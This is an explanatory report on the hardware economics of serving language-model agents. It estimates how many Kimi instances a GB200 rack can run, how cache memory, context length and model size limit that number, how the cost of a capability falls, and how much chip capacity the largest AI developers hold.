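Real systems lose time that the formulas leave out. Chips wait for each other's results, software takes time to schedule each step, and some experts receive more tokens than others. Epoch AI estimated these losses from 111 runs of Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia chips in SemiAnalysis' InferenceX benchmark. For each run, it compared the predicted and measured waiting times for the first token and for each later one, then chose the three values that brought the typical prediction closest to the measurement. These are the 65% efficiency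 for arithmetic, the 30% efficiency for memory bandwidth, which also covers data exchange between chips, and an extra 5 milliseconds per decode step, whatever the batch size.

Without these corrections, the formulas overestimated performance fivefold on average, though by less for the runs with the highest throughput. The corrections cut the estimate for the rack from over 600,000 output tokens per second to about 400,000. Both figures include speculative decoding, which lets the model produce several tokens per step.

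At 35 tokens per second each, 400,000 tokens per second can supply about 11,000 generating instances, or roughly 160 per chip.

The simple formulas give a similar answer. With the three corrections, a thousand steps for a batch of B requests take the larger of 1.5 × B / 0.65 and (869 + 0.5 × B) / 0.3 milliseconds, plus 5,000 milliseconds. At 35 tokens per second, the rack could serve about 10,200 requests, or 11,800 with the lower value for decode arithmetic. The corrections also raise the crossover from 869 to about 4,500 because they slow data movement more than arithmetic.

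A measurement on the same kind of rack implies a quarter as many instances as Epoch AI's estimate. In April 2026, SemiAnalysis recorded 12,576 tokens per second per chip for Kimi K2.5 at 36 tokens per second per user. This figure must include input tokens, since the users together could not have received that many output tokens. With roughly eight input tokens for each output token, each chip produces about 1,400 output tokens per second, and a rack of 72 produces about 100,000, enough for 2,800 instances.

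Part of the gap comes from speculative decoding, which SemiAnalysis didn't use in these runs. Epoch AI expects it to multiply total throughput by 1.6 to 2 when bandwidth is the limit. Software has also improved. In the April runs, a GB200 chip processed 6,885 tokens per second at 49 tokens per second per user. More recent results in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T* show 8,980 tokens per second at 64 tokens per second per user.

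Some evidence suggests that a rack can produce 400,000 tokens per second. Four of Nvidia's newer GB300 racks together reached "millions of tokens per second" on DeepSeek R1, or at least 500,000 per rack, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform*. But the model, the chips and the test were all different, and Epoch AI's largest calibration runs used far fewer than 72 chips. For Kimi with these input lengths, 2,800 instances is close to what SemiAnalysis has measured, and 11,000 is an estimate for a better-tuned system.

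### How many caches fit in memory

The weights take up 500 GB of the rack's HBM, which leaves 12.9 TB. At 35 KB per token, that is enough to cache about 370 million tokens.

| Context (tokens) | Cache per instance (GB) | Memory bound (instances) | Throughput bound at 35 tokens per second (instances) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.28 | 46,000 | 11,000 |
| 25,000 | 0.88 | 14,700 | 3,400 |
| 128,000 | 4.5 | 2,900 | 290 |

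The last column lowers the 400,000 tokens per second for longer inputs, based on Epoch AI's results. With 128,000-token inputs, the rack produces only about 10,000 output tokens per second because it uses most of its computation to process the inputs. Throughput is the tighter limit at all three lengths.

The memory bounds are for 72 chips sharing one copy of the weights. In SemiAnalysis' fastest runs, groups of 8 or 16 chips handled decode. If the rack were split into nine groups of eight chips and each group kept its own copy, the weights would take 4.5 TB in total, and the memory bound would fall to about 32,000 instances at 8,000 tokens and 2,000 at 128,000. The software's working space would lower these bounds further.

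With the 500 KB per token of Llama-3.1-405B, a rack could hold only about 200 instances with 128,000 tokens each.

*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) shows the effect of memory on real hardware by replaying recorded coding sessions on servers running DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion weights. A server with eight B200 chips had room for about 22 million tokens of cache, and one with eight B300s had room for 43 million. The B300 server has only about 1.5 times as much memory, 2.14 TB compared with 1.44 TB (SemiAnalysis, *AI Chips for LLM Inference*). But the weights, at 4 bits each, take up about 0.8 TB on both servers, which leaves about twice as much space for caches on the B300s.

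The B300 server was nearly full with 384 sessions running at once, which works out to about 112,000 tokens per session.

### When agents reuse their caches

Epoch AI treats each request as a single turn, so the rack processes the whole input from the beginning. A coding agent calls the model many times in one session, and each call repeats the earlier conversation with a little new text at the end. If the cache from the previous call is still available, the chips need to process only the new text.

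Quilici and colleagues found that the median call had about 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. One software system could reuse caches for more than 95% of the input. With 128,000 input tokens and 95% reuse, prefill would cover only 6,400 tokens. Each new token still needs attention over the whole context, but the amount of arithmetic falls by roughly a factor of 20.

Reuse does nothing for decode, because the chips still have to read the entire cache for every output token. It therefore shifts the limit from arithmetic to memory. The calibrated figures give a rough idea of how many instances the rack could serve if it reused everything:

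1. At 35 tokens per second, each step can last 28.6 milliseconds.
2. The fixed delay takes 5 milliseconds and reading the weights takes 2.9, which leaves 20.7 for reading caches.
3. At 30% of its rated bandwidth, the rack can read about 3.6 TB in that time.
4. That is enough for about 800 instances with 128,000 tokens each, or 12,800 with 8,000 tokens each.

At 128,000 tokens, reuse would therefore raise the number of generating instances from 290 to about 800. The gain could be larger, since only the 290 figure includes speculative decoding. If speculative decoding tripled the number of tokens per step, the rack could read caches fast enough for nearly every instance that fits in memory.

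Without it, the rack can read only 28% of its 12.9 TB of caches in the time for one step. The other 72% could belong to instances that are waiting for a tool or a person. If waiting caches stay in HBM, throughput limits the number of instances when they generate more than 28% of the time, and memory limits it otherwise. Zhu and colleagues found that instances generated 41% of the time during requests. At that rate, throughput would limit the rack to about 1,950 instances in progress. For whole sessions, with long gaps capped, they found a rate of 14.5%, at which memory would limit the rack to 2,900 instances, with about 420 generating at once.

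Quilici and colleagues also tested moving caches out of HBM to the server's ordinary memory. With 196 sessions, the B200 server had 73% of the input cached in HBM and nearly 20% in ordinary memory. With one software system, moving caches to ordinary memory and back gave 82% more output than recomputing them whenever they no longer fitted in HBM. Ordinary memory helps most when it is 1.5 to 3 times as large as the HBM available for caches, because it also stores copies of everything in HBM.

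A cache also has to be on the chips that receive the call. In one test with the model MiniMax M3 on GB200s, the system could in theory have reused 96% of the input but reused only 29%, because it sent calls to chips that didn't have the session's cache. The chips therefore processed about 18 times as many input tokens as necessary. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5 Feature-Stack Benchmark* reports about three times the throughput per chip after engineers added cache-aware routing, cache storage outside HBM, speculative decoding and separate chips for prefill. The benchmark used 24 GB200 chips and contexts of about 200,000 tokens.

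The AA-AgentPerf benchmark directly measures how many agents a system can serve at once, with reuse included. NVIDIA reports that a GB300 rack running DeepSeek V4 Pro serves 57.5 concurrent agents per chip, or about 4,100 per rack. Inputs averaged 27,000 tokens. NVIDIA gives the minimum speed as 30 tokens per second, although Artificial Analysis listed 20 when it launched the benchmark. NVIDIA's older H200 served 1.4 agents per chip.

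The steps above give a similar number for Kimi on a GB200 rack, about 4,100 instances with 25,000 tokens each. The match is partly coincidence, since the models and chips differ and the benchmark allows speculative decoding. But it suggests that a few thousand agents per rack is realistic at this context length.

The benchmark's agents also wait less than many real ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* gives tool delays of up to 5 seconds, with a median of about 1 second, and the agents never wait for a person. Most of the 4,100 agents are therefore probably generating at any moment. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, concurrency in its agent benchmark is instead the number of open sessions, and one session can run several subagents at once. The number of generating instances can therefore be higher or lower than the number of sessions.

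Total token throughput is a poor guide to the number of agents, because it can include input that the chips never process again. In a call with 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, input makes up more than 99% of the total. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* reports 4,579 tokens per second per chip on coding sessions, at 50 tokens per second per user. Dividing 4,579 by 50 gives about 90 instances per chip, but the true number is much lower if the 4,579 includes input.

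### Speed and cost

An operator can make each instance faster by using smaller batches or by spreading the model over more chips. Both raise the cost per token. Erdil explains the effect of adding chips with a simplified model. Let R be the time one chip would need to read all the weights, and N the number of chips that share the work. Reading then takes R/N. But the chips must also exchange results several times in each layer, and this takes longer when more chips take part. If k is the number of layers, times the exchanges per layer, times the delay for one message, the time per token is roughly

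2 × k × √N + R / N

Adding chips shortens the time per token until the added communication delay cancels the saving in reading time. The time per token is shortest when R/N = k × √N, where it equals 3 × R/N. Over that time, N chips use 3 × R of chip time for each step, compared with R for a single chip. In this model, serving at the highest possible speed therefore costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest service.

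For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, on H100s with 16-bit weights, R is about 42 milliseconds and k is about 0.32. Speed peaks at 234 tokens per second with 26 chips. A single chip would generate about 24 tokens per second if the weights fitted in its memory.

Real costs rise much more steeply than in the simplified model, which includes the delay of each message but assumes that the network can carry any amount of data. In practice, larger batches make the chips exchange more data, which slows every step. To serve users quickly, the operator has to reduce the batch below its balanced size, so fewer requests share each read of the weights.

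The network also affects how many instances the chips can serve at moderate speeds. SemiAnalysis measured about three times as much throughput per chip on the GB200 rack as on ordinary B200 servers, although the two chips have the same memory bandwidth and similar arithmetic speed. The rack's network lets more chips share Kimi's experts. When 16 chips share them instead of four, each chip holds 24 experts per layer instead of 96, so it reads fewer weights per step. But the chips must exchange data about 120 times per step. Each chip in the rack can send and receive 1.8 TB per second, whereas B200 servers have fast links between only eight chips, and connections beyond those are 36 times slower.

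Measurements of Kimi on GB200 racks show a steep tradeoff. The last column gives the number of instances generating at once per 72 chips, calculated from SemiAnalysis' results assuming eight input tokens for each output token.

| Speed per user (tokens per second) | Tokens per second per chip, input and output | Cost per million tokens | Generating instances per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8,980 | $0.06 | 1,120 |
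| 103 | 1,545 | $0.33 | 120 |
| 141 | 733 | $0.70 | 42 |

Raising each instance's speed from 64 to 141 tokens per second makes each token about 12 times as expensive and cuts the number of instances a rack can serve by a factor of 27.

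## How the cost of running a given capability falls, and what offsets it

The number of instances a rack can serve changes over time, because engineers improve the chips and the serving software and because developers replace the models. "AI is getting cheaper" can refer to three different rates:

- Throughput for a fixed model is the number of tokens per second a chip produces when the model, context length and speed per user stay the same. This is r in the throughput bound.
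- Cost for a fixed capability is the lowest cost of reaching a given standard, such as a test score, with any model.
- Cost of the current best model is the cost of running whichever model is most capable at the time.

The total computing power of AI chips has been rising quickly, while the computation needed to run a given capability has been falling quickly. The computation needed to run the best model can rise in the same year, because the best model keeps getting larger and doing longer tasks. The same stock of chips could then run many more instances with last year's best capability than it could a year earlier, but fewer instances of this year's best model.

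### Serving the same model more efficiently

Speculative decoding uses a small draft model to predict the next few tokens. The main model checks all the predictions in one step, keeps those before the first mistake and generates the next token itself. In some newer models, a small built-in component makes the predictions, a technique called multi-token prediction.

If the main model accepts each guess with probability p and the draft model makes k guesses, a step produces on average

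1 + p + p² + … + pᵏ = (1 − pᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − p) tokens

With four guesses and p = 0.75, this is about 3. Epoch AI also uses a factor of 3 for decode, but estimates that total throughput rises only 1.6 to 2 times, because guessing doesn't speed up prefill. If decode takes up a fraction f of the chips' time, tripling its speed multiplies total throughput by 1 / (1 − f + f/3), which is 1.6 when f is 56% and 2 when f is 75%.

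In this example, the main model does the arithmetic for five tokens and keeps about three. The extra work adds no time while the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle, waiting for memory. Once arithmetic is the bottleneck, speculative decoding no longer helps, so an operator with very large batches may gain little. At a fixed batch size, speculative decoding makes each instance faster without adding any instances. To serve more instances, the operator has to enlarge the batch until each one is back at its old speed, and the extra caches need memory.

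Storing a model's weights at lower precision frees memory for caches, and the benefit depends on what share of the memory the weights took up before. At 8 bits each, the weights of Kimi K2.6 need 1 TB. A server with eight H200s has 1.13 TB, which leaves only about 130 GB for caches. At 4 bits, about 630 GB is left, enough for nearly five times as many instances. On a rack of 72 GB200s, the same change adds only 4% to the space for caches. Storing the caches themselves at 8 bits instead of 16 doubles the number that fit on either system.

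Compressed attention reduces the cache further. To write a token, a model compares a query vector q with the key vector k of each earlier token. Kimi uses multi-head latent attention, which stores a shorter vector c instead of the keys and values. A fixed matrix W can rebuild the key as k = Wc, but the chips don't need to do that at every step, because

q · (Wc) = (Wᵀq) · c

Models that store compressed vectors transform the query once and compare it directly with those vectors. In a layer with 64 heads, each 128 numbers wide, ordinary attention stores 2 × 64 × 128, or 16,384, numbers per token, while a shared compressed vector might have 512. Epoch AI estimates that attention then takes roughly four times as much arithmetic, because each head compares 512 numbers instead of 128. The extra arithmetic is usually worthwhile during decode, when memory is the bottleneck.

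Sparse attention reduces how much of the cache the model reads, but not how much it stores. For each new token, the model uses only a limited number of earlier tokens. If it picks 2,000 out of 128,000, it reads 1/64 of the cache, plus whatever it needs to make the choice. The whole cache has to stay available because a later token may need a different part of the context. Sparse attention therefore raises the throughput bound much more than the memory bound.

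Operators can also run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips. Each group can then use the batch size and hardware that suit its stage, and a long prefill no longer delays other users' tokens. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that this split raises utilisation without changing any chip's peak speed. NVIDIA designed its Rubin CPX platform for this split, and *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) treats the platform as an early example of a wider move towards specialised chips for agents.

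Splitting the stages between two groups of chips means that each cache has to move from one group to the other. For a Kimi instance with 128,000 tokens, the cache is 4.5 GB. Moving it takes about 2.5 milliseconds over a GB200 rack's internal network, but 90 milliseconds over a connection 36 times slower, like those between B200 servers. The operator also has to guess how many chips each stage will need, and some chips sit idle if the guess is wrong.

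The gains from these methods don't simply multiply. Suppose that moving data takes three times as long as the arithmetic. Halving the data doubles throughput, but halving it again adds only 50%, because arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Overall, throughput triples instead of quadrupling.

The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports a 2.7-fold improvement from software as a whole on unchanged Nvidia hardware in MLPerf, an industry benchmark. This figure is hard to convert into a yearly rate for the whole stock of chips because software gains tend to be largest soon after a chip's launch, as the doubling on the B200 and the near standstill on the H200 showed.

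### The Inference Performance Index

Hardware improvements also raise throughput for a fixed model, but a chip's peak arithmetic speed is a poor measure of the gain. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) proposed an Inference Performance Index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* describes the standard workload, in which each request has 262,000 tokens of context already cached and adds about 1,000 new ones. The estimate depends on arithmetic speed, memory capacity and bandwidth, the network between chips, and support for low precision. Li combined the index with sales estimates to get the capacity of all chips sold so far.

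The chip stock's capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6 from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, while its peak 8-bit operations grew by a factor of 2.6. Capacity per H100-equivalent therefore rose by a factor of about 1.8, mostly because of Blackwell chips. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips provided about 73% of the stock's capacity for agents but only 50% of its peak 8-bit operations, which means they offered about 2.7 times as much agent capacity per operation as the other chips.

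A GB300 scores 8 times as high as an H200 on the index, although it has only 2.5 times the 8-bit speed, twice the memory and 1.7 times the bandwidth. A rough calculation for Kimi K2.6 shows how the index can rise by more than any of these. The calculation uses a speed of 35 tokens per second and the index's context length, at which one cache takes about 9.2 GB.

| | Server with 8 H200s | Rack with 72 GB300s | Ratio per chip |
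|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (TB) | 1.13 | 20.7 | 2.0 |
| Memory left after the weights (TB) | 0.63 | 20.2 | 3.6 |
| Instances that fit in memory, per chip | 8.6 | 31 | 3.6 |
| Instances per chip, limited by rated bandwidth | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |

The weights fill almost half of the H200 server's memory but less than 3% of the rack's, where 72 chips share one copy. The rack's advantage grows further when we account for chips realistically achieving less than their maximum bandwidth. At the 30% bandwidth efficiency that Epoch AI found for Kimi, the H200 server would need more than the 29 milliseconds available for each step just to read the weights once, so it could serve users only with speculative decoding or at a lower speed.

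The gain therefore depends on the model and the speed, so no single growth rate for a stock of chips applies to all workloads. The published 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 covers uncertainty about sales and the mix of chips, but the index also leaves out software maturity. If every chip reached only half its predicted throughput, as the GB300 did on Kimi K3, the growth rate wouldn't change. If only Blackwell chips fell short, growth would be below 4.6 but still at least 2.9.

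Growth in total agent capacity should slow from here. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, and the growth rate of total capacity tends to fall towards the growth rate of sales. Epoch AI similarly forecast in May 2026 that the capacity to serve a fixed model at a fixed context length would grow 3.4-fold a year.

The next chip generation also brings a smaller gain in agent capacity. A Rubin chip has about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300 by the index, but about 3.5 times the 8-bit speed by NVIDIA's published figures. Agent capacity per 8-bit operation therefore falls by more than a third, after more than tripling between the H200 and the GB300. One likely reason is that Rubin has the same 288 GB of memory as a GB300. As Rubin's share of new supply grows, growth in H100e will tend to overstate growth in agent capacity.

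### Reaching the same standard with less computation

The cost of running a given capability falls faster than the cost of running a given model because users can switch to a model that needs less computation for the same result.

Mixture-of-experts models are one reason the cost of running a given capability falls, because they use only some of their weights for each token. Applying Kimi K2.6's weights to a token takes about 1/31 of the arithmetic that a model of the same size would need if it used all its weights. The saving at equal capability is smaller, since the model that used all its weights would probably be more capable.

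In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model learns from worked answers instead of finding good solutions itself. It can come close to the larger model on the kinds of task in its training data but fall further behind on unfamiliar ones, so the gap between the two can be wider in daily use than on tests.

Better training data and methods let a smaller model reach the same standard. The cost of developing a model of a given quality falls about threefold each year, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of training tokens. If developers reduced both by the same factor, a threefold cut in training computation would make the model about 1.7 (√3) times smaller. The computation for each token it later reads or writes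 would also fall by about 1.7 times.

Developers can save more on inference by making the model smaller and training it on more text than would minimize the training cost. The extra training happens only once, while the smaller model needs less computation for every token, so the savings exceed the extra training cost if the model has many users.

### What the price studies measure

Three studies estimate how fast the price of a fixed capability falls.

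Epoch AI tracked, from April 2023 to March 2025, the price per token of models that reached a given performance level. It found that the price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level, with a median of 50.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They attributed a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms, after removing hardware gains and using open models to limit the effect of changing profit margins.

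*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, a 13-fold fall in cost each year. According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, Roodman and Bye measured the cost of answering one question from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with models that get at least 81.25% right. They extrapolated to years before 2023, when their data start.

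| Study | Unit of cost | Fall per year | Fall over two years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, to March 2025 | One token | 50 times (median) | 2,500 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run | 5 to 10 times | 25 to 100 times |
| Roodman and Bye | One test question | 13 times | 169 times |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the units. Models that reason at length before answering use many more tokens per question. If the price per token fell by a factor of 50 while the number of tokens per question rose by a factor of 4, the cost per question would fall by a factor of 12.5. No study shows that this is the explanation, and the tests and periods also differ. Cost per question is the better measure for estimating how much work the chips can do, because it includes the extra tokens.

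The measured fall in price also depends on the performance level chosen. The first model to reach a new level is often large and expensive, so the price can drop quickly when smaller models catch up. A study that starts when the first model reaches that level will find a faster fall than one that starts a year later. Developers may also train their models to do well on well-known tests, which would lower the cost of a given score more than the cost of other work.

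All three rates come from tests, and most test questions are short. The cost of running a coding agent depends heavily on the length of its context, which hardly affects the cost of answering a multiple-choice question. The rates therefore don't show that a day of a coding agent's work has become 13 times cheaper in a year.

### Why price is a poor guide to hardware use

The price of a token depends on more than the hardware time it takes:

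price per token = (cost of a chip-hour / tokens per chip-hour) × (1 + markup)

The number of instances that a given set of chips can serve depends only on tokens per chip-hour. Cheaper chip-hours let a company buy more chips with the same budget, and a lower markup does not change the hardware.

Token prices fell in 2026 while chip rents rose. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). Customers renewing contracts for Hopper chips were paying up to twice their original rate, and B300 rents had risen by more than 60% since the chip's introduction.

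Suppose a company rented B300s at 1.6 times the old rate and sold tokens at 0.4 times the old price. To keep the same markup, it would have to produce 1.6 / 0.4, or 4, times as many tokens per chip-hour. Better software could have provided some of that increase. The company could also have accepted a lower markup or moved its customers to smaller models. The changes in rental rates and token prices also cover different periods, and Nvidia benefits when investors believe that its chips hold their value. Prices and hardware use can change at different rates, but these figures aren't enough to determine how much more efficient the chips became.

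When chips are scarce, a seller can keep its prices high while its costs fall, so a slow fall in price doesn't prove that efficiency has stalled.

Combining a price trend with growth in the chip stock can count better hardware twice. If the price of a given capability falls by a factor of 13 a year and the chip stock grows by a factor of 2.6, multiplying the two suggests that capacity to run that capability grows 34-fold a year. But part of the fall in price comes from chips whose performance per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.49 a year, and the stock's growth, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), already includes that improvement. Dividing by 1.49 lowers the estimate to about 23-fold, which still assumes that markups stayed constant and that the test questions resemble the work the models would do.

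### Larger models

The best models keep growing. Kimi K2.6, which Epoch AI called the most capable open model in May 2026, has 1 trillion weights. NVIDIA lists 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.

How much a larger model reduces the number of instances depends on the speed of service. At 4 bits, Kimi K3's weights take up about 1,490 GB, three times as much as Kimi K2.6's. This comparison assumes that both models use the same amount of cache per token and reuse all of it, so that reading memory is the limit. With the losses Epoch AI measured, a GB200 rack needs about 8.6 milliseconds to read K3's weights and 2.9 milliseconds to read K2.6's.

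| Speed per instance | Time per step (ms) | Time left for caches, K2.6 (ms) | Time left for caches, K3 (ms) | Fall in the number of instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 tokens per second | 28.6 | 20.7 | 15.0 | 28% |
| 70 tokens per second | 14.3 | 6.4 | 0.7 | 90% |

If the model is three times as large, the rack can run about a quarter fewer instances at the lower speed and almost none at the higher speed. Speculative decoding would reduce the loss at 70 tokens per second, because each step could then take longer.

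Older chips lose more on larger models. Kimi K3's weights don't fit on a server with eight H200s, so an operator would have to connect two servers through slower links. NVIDIA says that a GB300 rack produces up to 15 times as many tokens per megawatt as H200 servers on DeepSeek V4 Pro, but up to 80 times as many on Kimi K3. Having to connect servers this way probably explains much of that difference, though both figures are a vendor's best cases. As models grow, part of the chip stock becomes a poor choice for serving the best model, though it can still serve smaller ones. The useful H in the throughput bound is therefore smaller than the total.

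### Longer contexts

Longer contexts can reduce the number of instances more than larger models do. In Epoch AI's calculations for Kimi, which leave out cache reuse, increasing the input from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens cuts output by a factor of 40.

Over a whole session, an agent that couldn't reuse its cache would face an even steeper increase in work. The coding sessions in Artificial Analysis' benchmark have up to 200 turns, with 5,000 to 131,000 tokens per request. Suppose an agent takes 200 turns and each adds 650 tokens:

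- With full reuse, the chips process 200 × 650, or 130,000, input tokens.
- Without reuse, they process 650 × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or about 13 million.

Reusing the cache cuts the input work by a factor of 100, but the cache must still be stored and read. With full reuse, a GB200 rack running Kimi could support an estimated 4,100 or so generating instances at 25,000 tokens of context, but only about 800 at 128,000. Making the context five times longer therefore cuts the number of instances to about a fifth, which is enough to offset roughly a year of growth from chip purchases and hardware improvements, as measured by Li's index.

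Agents can keep their contexts short by summarising old material or handing parts of a task to subagents. SemiAnalysis found that coding sessions launch several short-lived subagents at once, each with a fresh context. Each subagent is cheaper to serve than an instance carrying the whole conversation, but one task uses several instances, and demand for memory comes in bursts.

### More tokens per task

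The best models also generate more tokens per task, partly because they reason before they answer and partly because agents take many steps. The median call in SemiAnalysis' recorded sessions produces 413 output tokens. At that length, a session of 200 calls produces about 83,000 output tokens, about 83 times as many as the 1,000-token answer in Epoch AI's calculations.

When a task takes more tokens, each instance finishes fewer tasks per hour, so the number of human-equivalent workers falls. The number of instances that can run at once doesn't directly fall, because an instance that generates 35 tokens per second needs the same hardware whether its task takes 1,000 tokens or 83,000.

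Longer reasoning between tool calls also has an indirect effect, because it raises d, the share of time an agent spends generating. Suppose d starts at 41%, the share that Zhu and colleagues measured during requests. If the agent writes twice as much and its tools take as long as before, d rises to 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.59), or 58%, and the throughput bound on instances in progress falls by about 30%.

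Extra reasoning can still be worth its cost if it prevents failures. When a user can recognise a failed attempt and try again, the average cost of a completed task is

cost per completed task = cost per attempt / probability of success

A hypothetical small model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 25% of the time costs $4 per completed task. A larger one that costs $3 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs $3.33 per completed task. Neither figure includes the time spent checking failures. Users may therefore keep moving to more expensive models even though older capabilities are getting cheaper.

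At the prices Epoch AI used in May 2026, $300 paid for about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. Some of the price difference may be profit rather than running cost. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models on benchmarks has been rising, because the models are larger and write more reasoning tokens.

### How a tenfold gain can disappear

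In a hypothetical example, a group of chips has enough throughput to serve 1,000 instances and enough memory for 4,000. Half of the chip time for each token goes to the model's weights and half to the context. Software and faster chips then make both kinds of work ten times as efficient, but memory stays the same.

The developer also releases a new model that needs three times as much work on its weights per token and stores twice as much cache per token of context. Users then give it tasks with four times as much context.

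| Case | Work on weights | Work on context | Chip time per token | Throughput bound | Memory bound | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Tenfold gain, old model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| New model, old context | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| New model, longer context | 1.5 | 4.0 | 0.55 | 1,800 | 500 | 500 |

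The two work columns show the amounts before the tenfold gain. In the last row they add up to 5.5, which becomes 0.55 after dividing by ten, so the throughput bound still rises, but only by a factor of 1.8. Each cache is now eight times as large, so memory holds 500 instances, half as many as the chips could serve before anything improved. Doubling the memory would only bring the limit back to 1,000. The table also omits the extra memory that the larger weights would need.

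On the same chips, the old model with its old context could run 4,000 instances, eight times as many as the new one.

### When the ceiling for the best model falls

If the speed per instance, the share of time spent generating, the share of chips serving the best model and their utilisation all stay the same, the throughput bound for the best model falls when

growth in chip time per token > growth in the number of chips × growth in efficiency

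Growth in chip time per token here means the extra work from larger models and longer contexts, before any efficiency gain. The memory bound on the number of instances falls when each instance's cache grows faster than the total memory left after storing the weights. A fall in either the memory bound or the chip-time bound can reduce the maximum number of instances running at once, even if the other bound rises.

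Li's index gives a benchmark for the throughput condition because it combines growth in the number of chips with improvement in each chip. If capacity for a fixed workload grows 4.6 times in a year, the bound on instances of the best model falls if each needs more than 4.6 times as much chip time per token. If software also doubles throughput, the threshold is 9.2 times. If hardware capacity grows 3.3 times a year instead, the threshold is 3.3 times without the software improvement and 6.6 times with it.

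Increasing context from 25,000 to 128,000 tokens exceeds the hardware threshold of 4.6 even with full cache reuse. Without reuse, output falls by a factor of about 12 over the same range, which also exceeds the threshold of 9.2. Contexts won't necessarily grow that much every year, and developers can respond with compressed caches or smaller models. Epoch AI expects growing demand to raise the price of frontier capabilities. It also expects everyday users to shift to cheaper models, which should soon match today's best.

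## How much of the chip stock runs models, and the tokens it can produce

At the end of 2025, data centres were probably running AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s (H100e). The five largest AI developers used about 6 million of these, a large part of them for research and training. Other companies used the rest, partly for work unrelated to language models. The share s in the throughput bound is therefore far below 1 for any one model.

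### What the largest developers use

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the capacity available to five developers in December 2025. The estimates cover rented chips and chips that the developer or its parent company owns. SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's AI developer, formerly called xAI.

| Developer | Capacity (million H100e) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | Its own power disclosures |
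| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | Google's chip purchases and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | A rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | Meta's chip purchases and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | Published chip counts |

The OpenAI estimate converts 1.9 GW of power into a number of chips by assuming that OpenAI added the same mix of chips each year as Nvidia sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) checks the result against OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which would pay for 1.64 million H100e at typical hourly prices. The two estimates agree, which is good evidence because the spending method doesn't use the power figure. For 2024, however, the spending method gives an estimate about a third higher than the power method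 does.

Anthropic hasn't disclosed its power capacity. The 1.4 GW figure comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, so Epoch AI allows for a larger error. About half of that power probably ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide roughly a quarter less computing capacity per watt than the rest of Anthropic's chips. Two Amazon sites alone probably gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, which is consistent with a total above 1 million. Anthropic's reported spending is harder to reconcile with that total, because it was only 42% of OpenAI's in 2025, while the memo put Anthropic's power at about 75% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added much of its computing capacity late in the year, and Trainium chips are cheaper to rent, which could explain the gap.

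For Google DeepMind, the calculation is

capacity = chips Google owns × share installed × DeepMind's share

With the central values, this is 4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46, or 1.58 million H100e. Google has said its cloud business uses about half of its AI computing. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models account for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which gives the 46%. SemiAnalysis thinks DeepMind's training alone takes about 40% of Google's capacity. If both estimates were right, DeepMind would have had only about 0.2 million H100e left to serve its Gemini models to all of Google's users, so at least one estimate is probably inaccurate.

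The estimate for Meta works the same way. It assumes that the lab's share is about half, an assumption Epoch AI describes as "vibe-sy". SpaceXAI is the easiest to count because SpaceX has published the number of chips in its two Colossus data centres. The documentation gives 635,000 H100e instead of 615,000, a difference well within the margin of error.

The five central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million in operation. If chips took two quarters to install instead of one, the share would be closer to half.

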